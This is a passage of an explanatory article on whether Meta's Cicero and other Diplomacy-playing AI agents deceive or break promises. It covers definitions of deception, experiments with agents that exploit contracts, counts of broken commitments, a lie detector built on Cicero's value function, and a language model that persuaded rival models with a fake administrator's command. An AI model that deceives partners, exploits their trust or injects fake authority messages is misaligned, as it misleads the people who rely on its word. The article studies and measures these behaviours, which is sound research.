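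A promise would have to be extremely credible to prevent a profitable stab. For Cicero to pass up a gain of five points, the anchor would have to assign loyalty about 17 million times the probability of the stab. In the invented position from the first section, where stabbing an ally was worth about nine points more than loyalty, the ratio would have to be in the tens of trillions.

The designers could have increased λ so that Cicero would need a larger gain to break a promise. At λ = 0.1, the same promise would add about 17 points to the gain required. But λ applies to every order Cicero gives, so a higher λ would also have made it copy ordinary human mistakes.

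### How a partner's agreement can cause the stab

The calculation so far holds the estimated scores fixed, but an agreement usually changes them too. If England promises to withdraw, Cicero's planner assigns a higher probability to a withdrawal. This can make peace more attractive, but it can also make a stab more attractive, because England would be less well defended.

In an invented example, Cicero plays France and can either keep the peace with England or attack. Its expected score depends on whether England withdraws its fleet.

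| Cicero's choice | England withdraws | England stays | Expected score before the agreement | Expected score after the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 30% | 28% | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Attack | 34% | 26% | 28.4% | 32.8% |

Before the agreement, the planner estimates a 30% chance that England will withdraw. Peace has the better expected score, so Cicero plans for peace and sincerely proposes that both sides withdraw. When England agrees, the planner raises its estimate to 85%, which makes an attack worth 3.1 points more than peace. The agreement also raises the gain needed for Cicero to choose an attack, but only to 1.17 points, so Cicero attacks.

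Cicero's proposal matched its plan when it sent the message, and it changed the plan only after England accepted. The developers' account of a change of mind is therefore accurate in this example. But England's acceptance caused the change, and Cicero would not have attacked if England had refused, so England would reasonably feel that it had walked into a trap.

Cicero chooses proposals that serve its own interests, which could make such cases more common, because its expected score will often rise when a partner moves units away from their shared border. This doesn't always lead to a stab, as in the published example where England agreed to withdraw and Cicero kept its side of the deal.

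*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that honesty is a property of a whole system, so honest parts can still combine to produce deception. He suggests that Cicero may have learned which statements lead to profitable betrayals. It could not have learned this directly from self-play, because those games contained no messages. But self-play could have trained the value function to give high scores to positions that offer a good chance to betray an ally, and the rest of Cicero could then have proposed moves that led to them.

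### How much revenge the planner could foresee

A person considering breaking a promise usually thinks about how the victim will behave for the rest of the game. Cicero's value function did not take messages as input, so it could learn that attacks provoke retaliation but not that broken promises provoke more of it.

The simulated players in Cicero's training games retaliated because a penalty kept them close to human behaviour. In another Reddit answer from MetaAI_Official, Noam Brown explained that the penalty matters most when a player has little left to gain. If Cicero was sure to lose whatever it did, it tried to play like a person, which could include retaliating against whoever had attacked it. The simulated victims in its training games would tend to do the same.

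For example, suppose a victim can retaliate or do something else that scores half a point better. At the anchor strength of 0.03 that the designers used in self-play, the better score raises the odds of the alternative by only about 18%. If most people would retaliate in that position, most simulated victims will too. The attacker then does worse in later turns, so training lowers the value function's estimate for positions that follow an attack.

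But the function can learn only the average loss from retaliation. Suppose an attacker loses two points to retaliation after an ordinary attack and six after a broken promise, and a quarter of attacks break a promise. The function would learn a loss of three points for both, making Cicero slightly too cautious about attacking open enemies and far too willing to betray partners. The board may reduce this error a little, because an undefended border suggests that the two players had an agreement.

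This helps explain another of Goff's remarks, quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, that "backstabbing tends to get devalued by CICERO" and that honest cooperation gave it clearly better results. A value function that has learned about retaliation will give many stabs a low value, whether or not they break a promise.

### Lying, breaking a promise and misleading

The developers and their critics judged deception by different standards. The developers counted a message as a lie only if it contradicted the speaker's plan and was meant to mislead. By this standard, changing a plan after sending a message does not make the message a lie, and a mismatch between a message and the plan is at most an accident. This standard matches a common moral distinction, but outsiders can apply it only if they know what Cicero planned.

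Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. They deliberately leave open whether an AI system has beliefs or intentions. They argue that risk should be judged by whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human. This standard usefully prevents developers from excusing a harmful pattern by pointing to the program's internal plans. It is also close to the victim's point of view, since England was equally exposed whether Cicero's promise was false when sent or its plan changed afterwards.

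Park and colleagues' definition of deception requires a systematic pattern, and a few selected cases cannot show how common the behaviour was. The definition also requires that the false beliefs serve some goal other than telling the truth. Cicero partly met this condition, because one of its filters removed some messages that would have lowered its expected score. But the language model learned by imitating people, and no training process rewarded it for lies that won games. The phrase "learned to deceive", which Park and colleagues use, suggests a more direct process than the one described in the Cicero paper.

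Park and colleagues require that a commitment be honest when made and that the speaker later uphold it. *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that the second condition is too strict. It gives the example of two people who agree to rent a flat together. The agreement is deceptive if one of them has already signed a lease elsewhere, but not if one of them later receives a dream job offer in another town and says so at once. The author adds that Cicero never gave such a warning, and thinks that Meta was wrong to describe betrayals as changes of mind and that its critics were wrong to treat every broken commitment as dishonest.

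Warning a partner before breaking an agreement would rarely make sense in Diplomacy, because the partner could prepare a defence. The rules also allow lies and broken agreements, so Cicero's conduct was legitimate play. That does not settle whether it was deceptive, since people consider bluffing in poker deceptive but not cheating.

Even a sincere promise from Cicero could mislead. In the No Priors episode *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans*, Brown recalled a player who was nervous about Cicero's units near the border. Cicero was planning to go the other way, and it assured the player "100%" that it would not attack and gave its word. Brown presented this message as honest, and it did match Cicero's plan. But giving your word also implies that you won't drop the plan as soon as a better option appears. Cicero could not truthfully offer that assurance, because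 its next search might change the plan within seconds.

Cicero's silences are harder to classify as deception or honesty. Players have no duty to announce their attacks, and Goff told Vice that Cicero usually answered honestly when someone asked it a specific question. He also said that it had learned on its own not to volunteer information, but this account omits the filter that the designers built for that purpose. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as an example of an agent that can hide information without an explicit model of its opponent. That description doesn't fit the filter, which predicted how the recipient would respond to each candidate message and led Cicero to withhold some information because of those predictions.

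Premeditation is the most serious charge against Cicero and the least well supported. Park and colleagues write that Cicero planned in advance to build a fake alliance and exploit it. That would have required a plan spanning several messages, in which Cicero won England's trust, waited for England to accept, and then sent Germany in. But Cicero's planner chose orders for one turn, did not plan sequences of messages, and started again whenever a message arrived. The North Sea exchange, which resembles a premeditated plot, more likely came from a language model trained on the messages of people who did plot and a planner that did not enforce the promises in Cicero's messages.

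Making an agent more trustworthy requires a different remedy for each kind of failure. A better filter would catch more mismatches, but it would not stop the agent from changing its plan after sending a sincere message. To address that, the planner would need a penalty for breaking promises, or a rule that it must tell a partner when the plan changes. An agent that plans one turn at a time could also avoid promises about later turns, or say that it might reconsider.

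## 2022 to 2026: Tests of how often agents keep agreements

Determining whether Cicero broke agreements more often than people do requires counts, not a handful of disputed cases. Researchers have counted messages that the sender knew to be false, promised orders that the sender never gave, and formal contracts that an agent violated. Their rates range from below 1% to above 50%, partly because some researchers divided by all messages and others only by promises.

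### How often people lie

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, had players from the Diplomacy community mark whether each message they sent was truthful and whether they believed each message they received. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, report that the players sent 17,289 messages over twelve games and marked 842 of them, about 5%, as lies. With seven players in a game, that is about ten lies per player per game.

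Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the lies by keyword. Only 286 mentioned an action such as a move, a support or an attack, so lies about orders made up less than 2% of all messages. Another 28 contained words such as "trust" or "friend", and more than half of the lies contained none of the keywords.

These figures are only a rough guide to the data behind Cicero's anchor policy, because that data came from different players, who did not have to label their lies. The figures also measure sincerity rather than promise-keeping.

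Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, looked for signs of coming betrayal in messages between pairs of allies. In friendships that lasted, the two players' language was balanced. A sudden change in the balance of positive sentiment, politeness or talk about future plans signalled a betrayal, even when the victim did not see it coming. An anchor policy that takes messages as input, like Cicero's, could in principle learn to predict betrayals from such changes, but Diplodocus had no access to messages.

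### Contracts for one turn

Cicero broke promises for several reasons, which are hard to separate in its games. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) isolated one of them, the freedom to choose orders again after making an agreement. The DeepMind team started with the agents from *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, which had learned from human games and then trained further without a penalty for departing from human play. They kept the networks fixed and added only ways to negotiate, so an agent that keeps its agreements and one that breaks them can have exactly the same tactical skill.

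The agents make agreements through contracts rather than in English. A contract limits what two players may order on the next turn. In the simpler protocol, the only contract is peace, which means that neither side may move into a province the other occupies or a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. It takes effect if both propose it. In the richer protocol, a contract names every order that both sides will give. Each agent may propose one contract to each other player, then chooses among all the proposed contracts that involve it. A contract takes effect only if both sides choose it.

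To judge a contract, an agent simulates the next turn with and without it and estimates both players' chances of winning. It then looks for the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose each side has a 14% chance without a deal. A contract that raises their chances to 20% and 15% gives gains of 6 and 1 percentage points, with a product of 6. One that raises both to 17% gives gains of 3 points each, with a product of 9. The agent prefers the even deal, although the two sides gain less in total, and its partner is more likely to accept it.

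Kramár and colleagues first made the contracts binding. Agents that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones under the richer protocol, and up to 56% more often with peace contracts alone. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators. If the seven win rates total 100%, then at the highest ratio six negotiators each won about 15.6% of games and the one silent agent won 6.3%. An equal share would be 14.3%, so the ratio is high mostly because the silent agent won less often.

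### Agents that choose again

The researchers then let agents break contracts. They compared two kinds of deviator with the Baseline Negotiators, which always comply.

A Simple Deviator agrees to a contract and then chooses its orders as if no contract existed. It may still comply by accident if the agreed orders are the ones it would have chosen anyway.

A Conditional Deviator treats an agreement as binding only on its partner. It samples candidate actions from its ordinary policy, including ones that violate the agreement. It then simulates the next turn many times for each candidate, with the partner restricted to the promised actions, and plays the candidate with the highest average value.

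Over 10,000 games for each mix of players, the Simple Deviators won significantly more often than the Baseline Negotiators, and the Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. The Simple Deviator gains an advantage because it can choose its orders freely while its partner remains bound by the contract. The Conditional Deviator also exploits the information the contract gives about its partner's orders, and under the richer protocol the contract specifies all of them.

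The Conditional Deviator is an extreme version of a pattern in Cicero's design. In the invented example where England agreed to withdraw its fleet, Cicero gave the withdrawal an 85% chance and valued an attack at 3.1 points more than peace. A Conditional Deviator would treat the withdrawal as certain and put the gain at four points. Cicero's own promise also raised the gain it needed by about half a point, but a Conditional Deviator has no anchor and so doesn't need this extra gain. The win rates of Conditional Deviators give some idea of how much a planner can gain by choosing again after an agreement when nothing restrains it and its partners never react.

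### What punishment does

Real partners do react, and Kramár and colleagues tested two reactions. A Binary Negotiator stops making contracts with a player who has broken one, for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to hurt the offender. If $V_i$ is its own estimated chance of winning and $V_j$ is the offender's, it chooses actions that maximize

$$V_i - \alpha V_j, \qquad \alpha = 1.$$

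Suppose the victim of a broken contract has a 20% chance of winning if it plays on as usual, and the offender has 25%. If the victim strikes back, their chances are 18% and 15%. A Baseline Negotiator would play on. A Sanctioning Agent would strike back, because 18 − 15 is more than 20 − 25. This lowers its own chance by two percentage points and the offender's by ten. Neither kind of defender breaks contracts, and both behave like Baseline Negotiators among players who comply, so they keep the benefits of cooperation.

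Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage, though the deviators could still win more often when the game had few Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning Agents did better, and when they outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent.

The Conditional Deviators lost because they kept breaking contracts for the slightest gain, usually early in the game. They look one turn ahead and estimate the value of everything after that with a function that was fixed before anyone punished them. Cicero's value function had a similar gap, since it did not take messages as input. Punishment makes such an agent lose more often, but it can't deter the agent unless the agent's own calculation accounts for it.

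### When learned deviators break their word

Kramár and colleagues' Learned Deviator complies with every contract until a turn when its immediate gain from deviating is above one threshold and the other players' remaining ability to retaliate is below another. From then on it behaves as a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tested many pairs of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, running more than 40,000 games for each pair, and kept the pair with which the agent won most often.

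| | Peace contracts | Contracts naming every order |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first violation | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a violation | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage in wins over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The best deviator rarely broke a contract, and when it did, it waited until about four fifths of the game had passed. It won more than half of those games, but this overstates the value of breaking a contract, because the thresholds made it deviate only when it was already strong and its victims were weak. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than each Sanctioning Agent. If the win rates add up to 100%, that means it won about 14.5% of games, against 14.3% for each Sanctioning Agent.

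Like the agents, people sometimes keep their promises for most of a game and then break one decisively. Kramár and colleagues found the resemblance striking because their agents had trained without human regularization after the initial imitation. They suggest that the game itself may explain it, since a late betrayal works well for people and agents alike when the victim can no longer respond.

The Learned Deviator still plans one turn at a time, with the same networks as the Conditional Deviator. This is good evidence that planning afresh each turn doesn't by itself make an agent unreliable. The agent needs an estimate of how much a violation will hurt it later, and a crude estimate is enough if someone tunes it on complete games. Cicero's anchor also set a minimum gain for breaking a promise, but that minimum came from human habits and a small λ, and Cicero's designers did not tune it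 to the damage that a broken promise does.

The result depends on unusually reliable punishment. Sanctioning Agents make exact contracts, detect every violation on the next turn and never forgive one. Promises in English are vaguer, and a human victim may decide that revenge isn't worth it. Punishing also hurts the punisher, especially when many players deviate, so agents that kept learning might stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to an equilibrium. They suggest having the same players meet repeatedly, so that each has a reputation to protect. The tournaments for Diplodocus and Cicero removed that incentive by keeping the agents anonymous.

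### Cicero among people who were expecting it

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games between people and copies of Cicero. Each game had two to four people, and Cicero filled the other seats, for a total of 69 human and 99 Cicero seats. The people came from Diplomacy forums and earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Unlike Cicero's opponents in the 2022 league, they knew they were playing with a program and had to guess which players it controlled. By the end of a game, they could guess fairly well, especially if they had played with Cicero before.

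A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Cicero held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games by chance. It also averaged more supply centres than humans for every country, though the difference for Italy was small (4.1 against 3.9).

To compare players' promises with their orders, the researchers had to extract the promises from ordinary sentences. They trained a parser to turn a message into an abstract meaning representation, a structured record of who does what to whom. For "I will support you there", the parser must identify which unit would give the support and where "there" is. People annotated 8,878 utterances for the parser. About half contained no move, and only 598 of the rest stated every detail.

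The researchers also asked people to enter their intended orders before each round of negotiation, and logged Cicero's plan at the same point. With the plan, the messages and the final orders, they could define two events:

- A player breaks a commitment by promising an order, or agreeing to one that someone else proposed, and then not giving it.
- A player persuades another by suggesting an order that was missing from the other's initial plan and appears in the final orders.

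The first definition of deception covers players who honestly change their minds without telling their partner. Wongkamjan and colleagues include these cases because the partner is left with a false belief. By this standard, Cicero's developers could not excuse a broken promise by saying that Cicero had changed its plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Successful attempts at persuasion |
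|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Cicero broke about half as many commitments per message as people did, but it also wrote about twice as many messages. On average, each copy of Cicero broke nearly as many commitments per game (1.3) as each person did (1.4). The paper does not report the share of promises that a player breaks, which is the rate that matters most to a partner.

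The detector also made many errors. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments it reported were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. If it made these errors equally often for everyone, the comparison still holds, and the true counts are about 28% lower than those in the table. But people leave out more details and discuss a plan over many messages, so the detector may have made more mistakes with them. It also can't recognize a broken alliance. In one game, a person playing Italy deceived Cicero by agreeing to work together against Austria, and the detector missed it because neither side had named an order.

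The count covers only orders for the current turn, so it includes plans that changed after a message and messages that were false from the start. It excludes vague promises about later turns and silence about a planned attack, which make up much of what critics objected to in Cicero's play. For current-turn orders, at least, there is no sign that replanning after every message made Cicero less reliable than the people it played with.

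### Suspicion and grudges

The human players, however, marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. Their suspicions were very weak evidence of lying. Among the 2,276 messages between people, senders marked 45 as lies and recipients marked 162, but only five were marked by both. Marking 162 messages at random would have caught about three of the 45 lies.

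People also lied to Cicero more than to each other. They marked as lies 273 of their messages to Cicero and 45 of their messages to other people, which Wongkamjan and colleagues report as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, the figures are about 5.3% and 2.0%. Peskov and colleagues had found a rate of 5% among people, so the people in these games lied to Cicero at about the usual rate but were unusually honest with each other.

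The researchers think people lied more to Cicero than to each other because they believed it does not hold grudges. A player who expects to be forgiven has less reason to be honest. The belief was partly right, because Cicero's planner kept no record of who had lied. But people broke slightly fewer commitments per message with Cicero than with each other. Many of the lies they marked may have been about other players or the state of an alliance, which the detector of broken commitments could not check.

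Cicero tried to persuade in about 8% of its messages, as people did, but people took up its suggestions only half as often as they took up each other's. Cicero was itself hard to persuade, which fits a planner in which messages can change the forecasts but have little direct weight in Cicero's own choice of move. Its lower success rate at persuading people may come partly from how persuasion was defined. A player who was already planning the suggested move does not count as persuaded, and Cicero proposes moves that its planner already rates as plausible for that player.

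### Turning the planner's values into a warning

Estimates of what an agent could gain by betraying a player can also help that player. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues used Cicero's value function to detect offers that are too good to be true, a method they call CTRL-D ("counterfactual reinforcement learning against deception").

One player asks another for certain orders and promises orders of its own in return. The recipient can accept or stick to its earlier plan, and the proposer can keep its word or cheat. If $R$ is the recipient's expected score and $P$ is the proposer's, the method calculates three differences:

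$$\text{Bait} = R(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - R(\text{decline}, \text{keep})$$

$$\text{Switch} = R(\text{accept}, \text{keep}) - R(\text{accept}, \text{cheat})$$

$$\text{Edge} = P(\text{accept}, \text{cheat}) - P(\text{decline}, \text{cheat})$$

Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting if the offer is honest. Switch is what the recipient loses by accepting if the offer is dishonest, and Edge is what the proposer gains in that case.

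In an invented example, Austria asks Italy to move its army from Venice to Tyrolia and promises to stay in Trieste. Austria could instead move into Venice once the Italian army has left.

| | Austria stays in Trieste | Austria attacks Venice |
|---|---|---|
| Italy moves to Tyrolia | Italy 20%, Austria 15% | Italy 11%, Austria 21% |
| Italy stays in Venice | Italy 17%, Austria 15% | Italy 17%, Austria 14% |

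The Bait is 20 − 17 = 3 points, the Switch is 20 − 11 = 9 and the Edge is 21 − 14 = 7. Italy has a reason to accept, a lot to lose and a partner with a strong motive to cheat.

The three numbers measure Austria's temptation, not its intention, so they would be the same if Austria were honest. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore fed them and a numerical encoding of the message into a small neural network. They trained the network on messages from the games of Peskov and colleagues, then tested it on 1,000 other messages from those games, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. For comparison, they gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small general language model, the same task and the orders Cicero's planner expected from the sender.

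| Method | Share of flagged messages that were lies | Share of lies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95% | 24% |
| CTRL-D with corrected readings of the offers | 96% | 30% |
| Earlier network by Peskov and colleagues | 26% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging the message directly | 9.5% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing promised and expected orders | 15% | 6.5% |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. The other was an offer from Germany to Russia, and Germany kept its word although it could have gained by betraying Russia. Llama 3.1 8B, judging the messages directly, flagged nearly half of them and would have caught almost as many lies by picking the same number at random. It tended to treat any difference from the expected orders as deceit, although a player usually has several reasonable options. Llama 3.1 8B is far less capable than current models, so its results are weak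 evidence of how well they would do.

The researchers wanted to catch as many lies as possible, even at the risk of some false alarms, but their method raises few false alarms and misses many lies. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal, so there was nothing to calculate. The method is most useful against lies that ask for a particular move.

The researchers then ran the method on messages from a much larger collection of games supplied by Meta, which included games with Cicero. It flagged 1.4% of the messages. Human reviewers compared the flagged promises with the sender's final orders and judged 73% of them deceptive. If about 5% of all the messages were lies, as in the earlier games, the method caught roughly a fifth of the lies. The reviewers could confirm that a sender had broken a promise, but not that the sender had meant to.

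The tests did not include live games, so nobody knows whether players would heed such warnings or play better with them. Cicero's planner similarly forecasts whether a partner will attack, but it uses the forecast only to choose its orders. CTRL-D shows the recipient of an offer the same kind of incentive that can lead a planner to break an agreement.

### Language models with no Diplomacy training

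General language models have learned from human writing, but no penalty ties their moves to human play during a game. They can therefore be used to study whether a strong player needs such a penalty to be reliable. Every's *AI Diplomacy* matched a dozen of them against each other, partly to see whether models designed as faithful assistants would keep their word in a competition.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) introduced software that describes the board in text, so an ordinary language model can play full-press Diplomacy without special training. The researchers measured promise-keeping for four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them.

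| Model | Neutrality | Defence | Attack | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% | 44% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% | 46% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% | 51% |

The figures are the shares of promises broken. For Qwen3 and Mistral Small, the last column is the average of the other four, weighted by how often the model made each kind of promise.

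These rates can't be compared with Cicero's much lower 0.8%, because Duffy and colleagues divided by the number of promises and Wongkamjan and colleagues by the number of all messages. All four models mostly kept promises of neutrality, which a player can keep by doing nothing, and mostly broke promises to support or attack, which require particular orders. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as an emerging sense of strategic cost, but incompetence could explain much of it. In the same paper's benchmark, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of models' orders as invalid, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Agreement between runs of the judge was also only moderate.

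Kimi K2 broke the most promises partly because nearly half of its promises were about joint attacks. With the same mix of promises as Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would have broken about 48% of them, still well above Gemini's 35%. The two models differ most on promises of neutrality and defence, where incompetence is a less plausible explanation for breaking them.

Kimi K2 was also one of the two best players in the benchmark, in which each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. The other was OpenAI's o3, which did about as well by playing differently. Other players usually rate a model less favourably as it gains territory, but they continued to rate o3 well even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that friendship was keeping o3 from taking its allies' centres, so they repeated the games without talk. On a score that combines survival, territory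 and early victory, o3 had led Kimi K2 by only 0.65 points with talk, which could easily be chance. Without talk it led by 3.1 points, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

This fits their explanation, but they did not test whether the change in the lead was larger than chance would produce, and Kimi K2 might simply gain more than o3 from negotiating. They also did not count o3's broken promises. o3's good relations show that its partners trusted it, but a successful deceiver could also earn that trust.

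In another experiment, lies worked easily on players that had no planner to check them. Duffy and colleagues set up a game in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies were more persuasive than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The most successful method was to include a fake administrator's command in the message. Mistral Small played all six other powers, so other models may be harder to fool.

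Outside Diplomacy, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier language models readily break public promises when it serves their interests. In its games, a model receives a prompt stating what it has announced and how many others have announced the same action. It then chooses what to do, with instructions to get the best outcome for itself. The threat of later revenge deterred the Learned Deviators from breaking agreements, but that threat is absent when a model makes only one decision.

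The evidence so far suggests that agents can play well without frequent stabbing even when they are not anchored to human play. The Learned Deviators had no such anchor but honoured nearly all their contracts, because their thresholds for deviating had been tuned among partners who punished every violation. However, they had first learned from human games, as language models first learn from human writing, and their contracts were formal ones with other programs. No published test has yet shown an agent that learned without human data keeping its promises to people while playing at an expert level.
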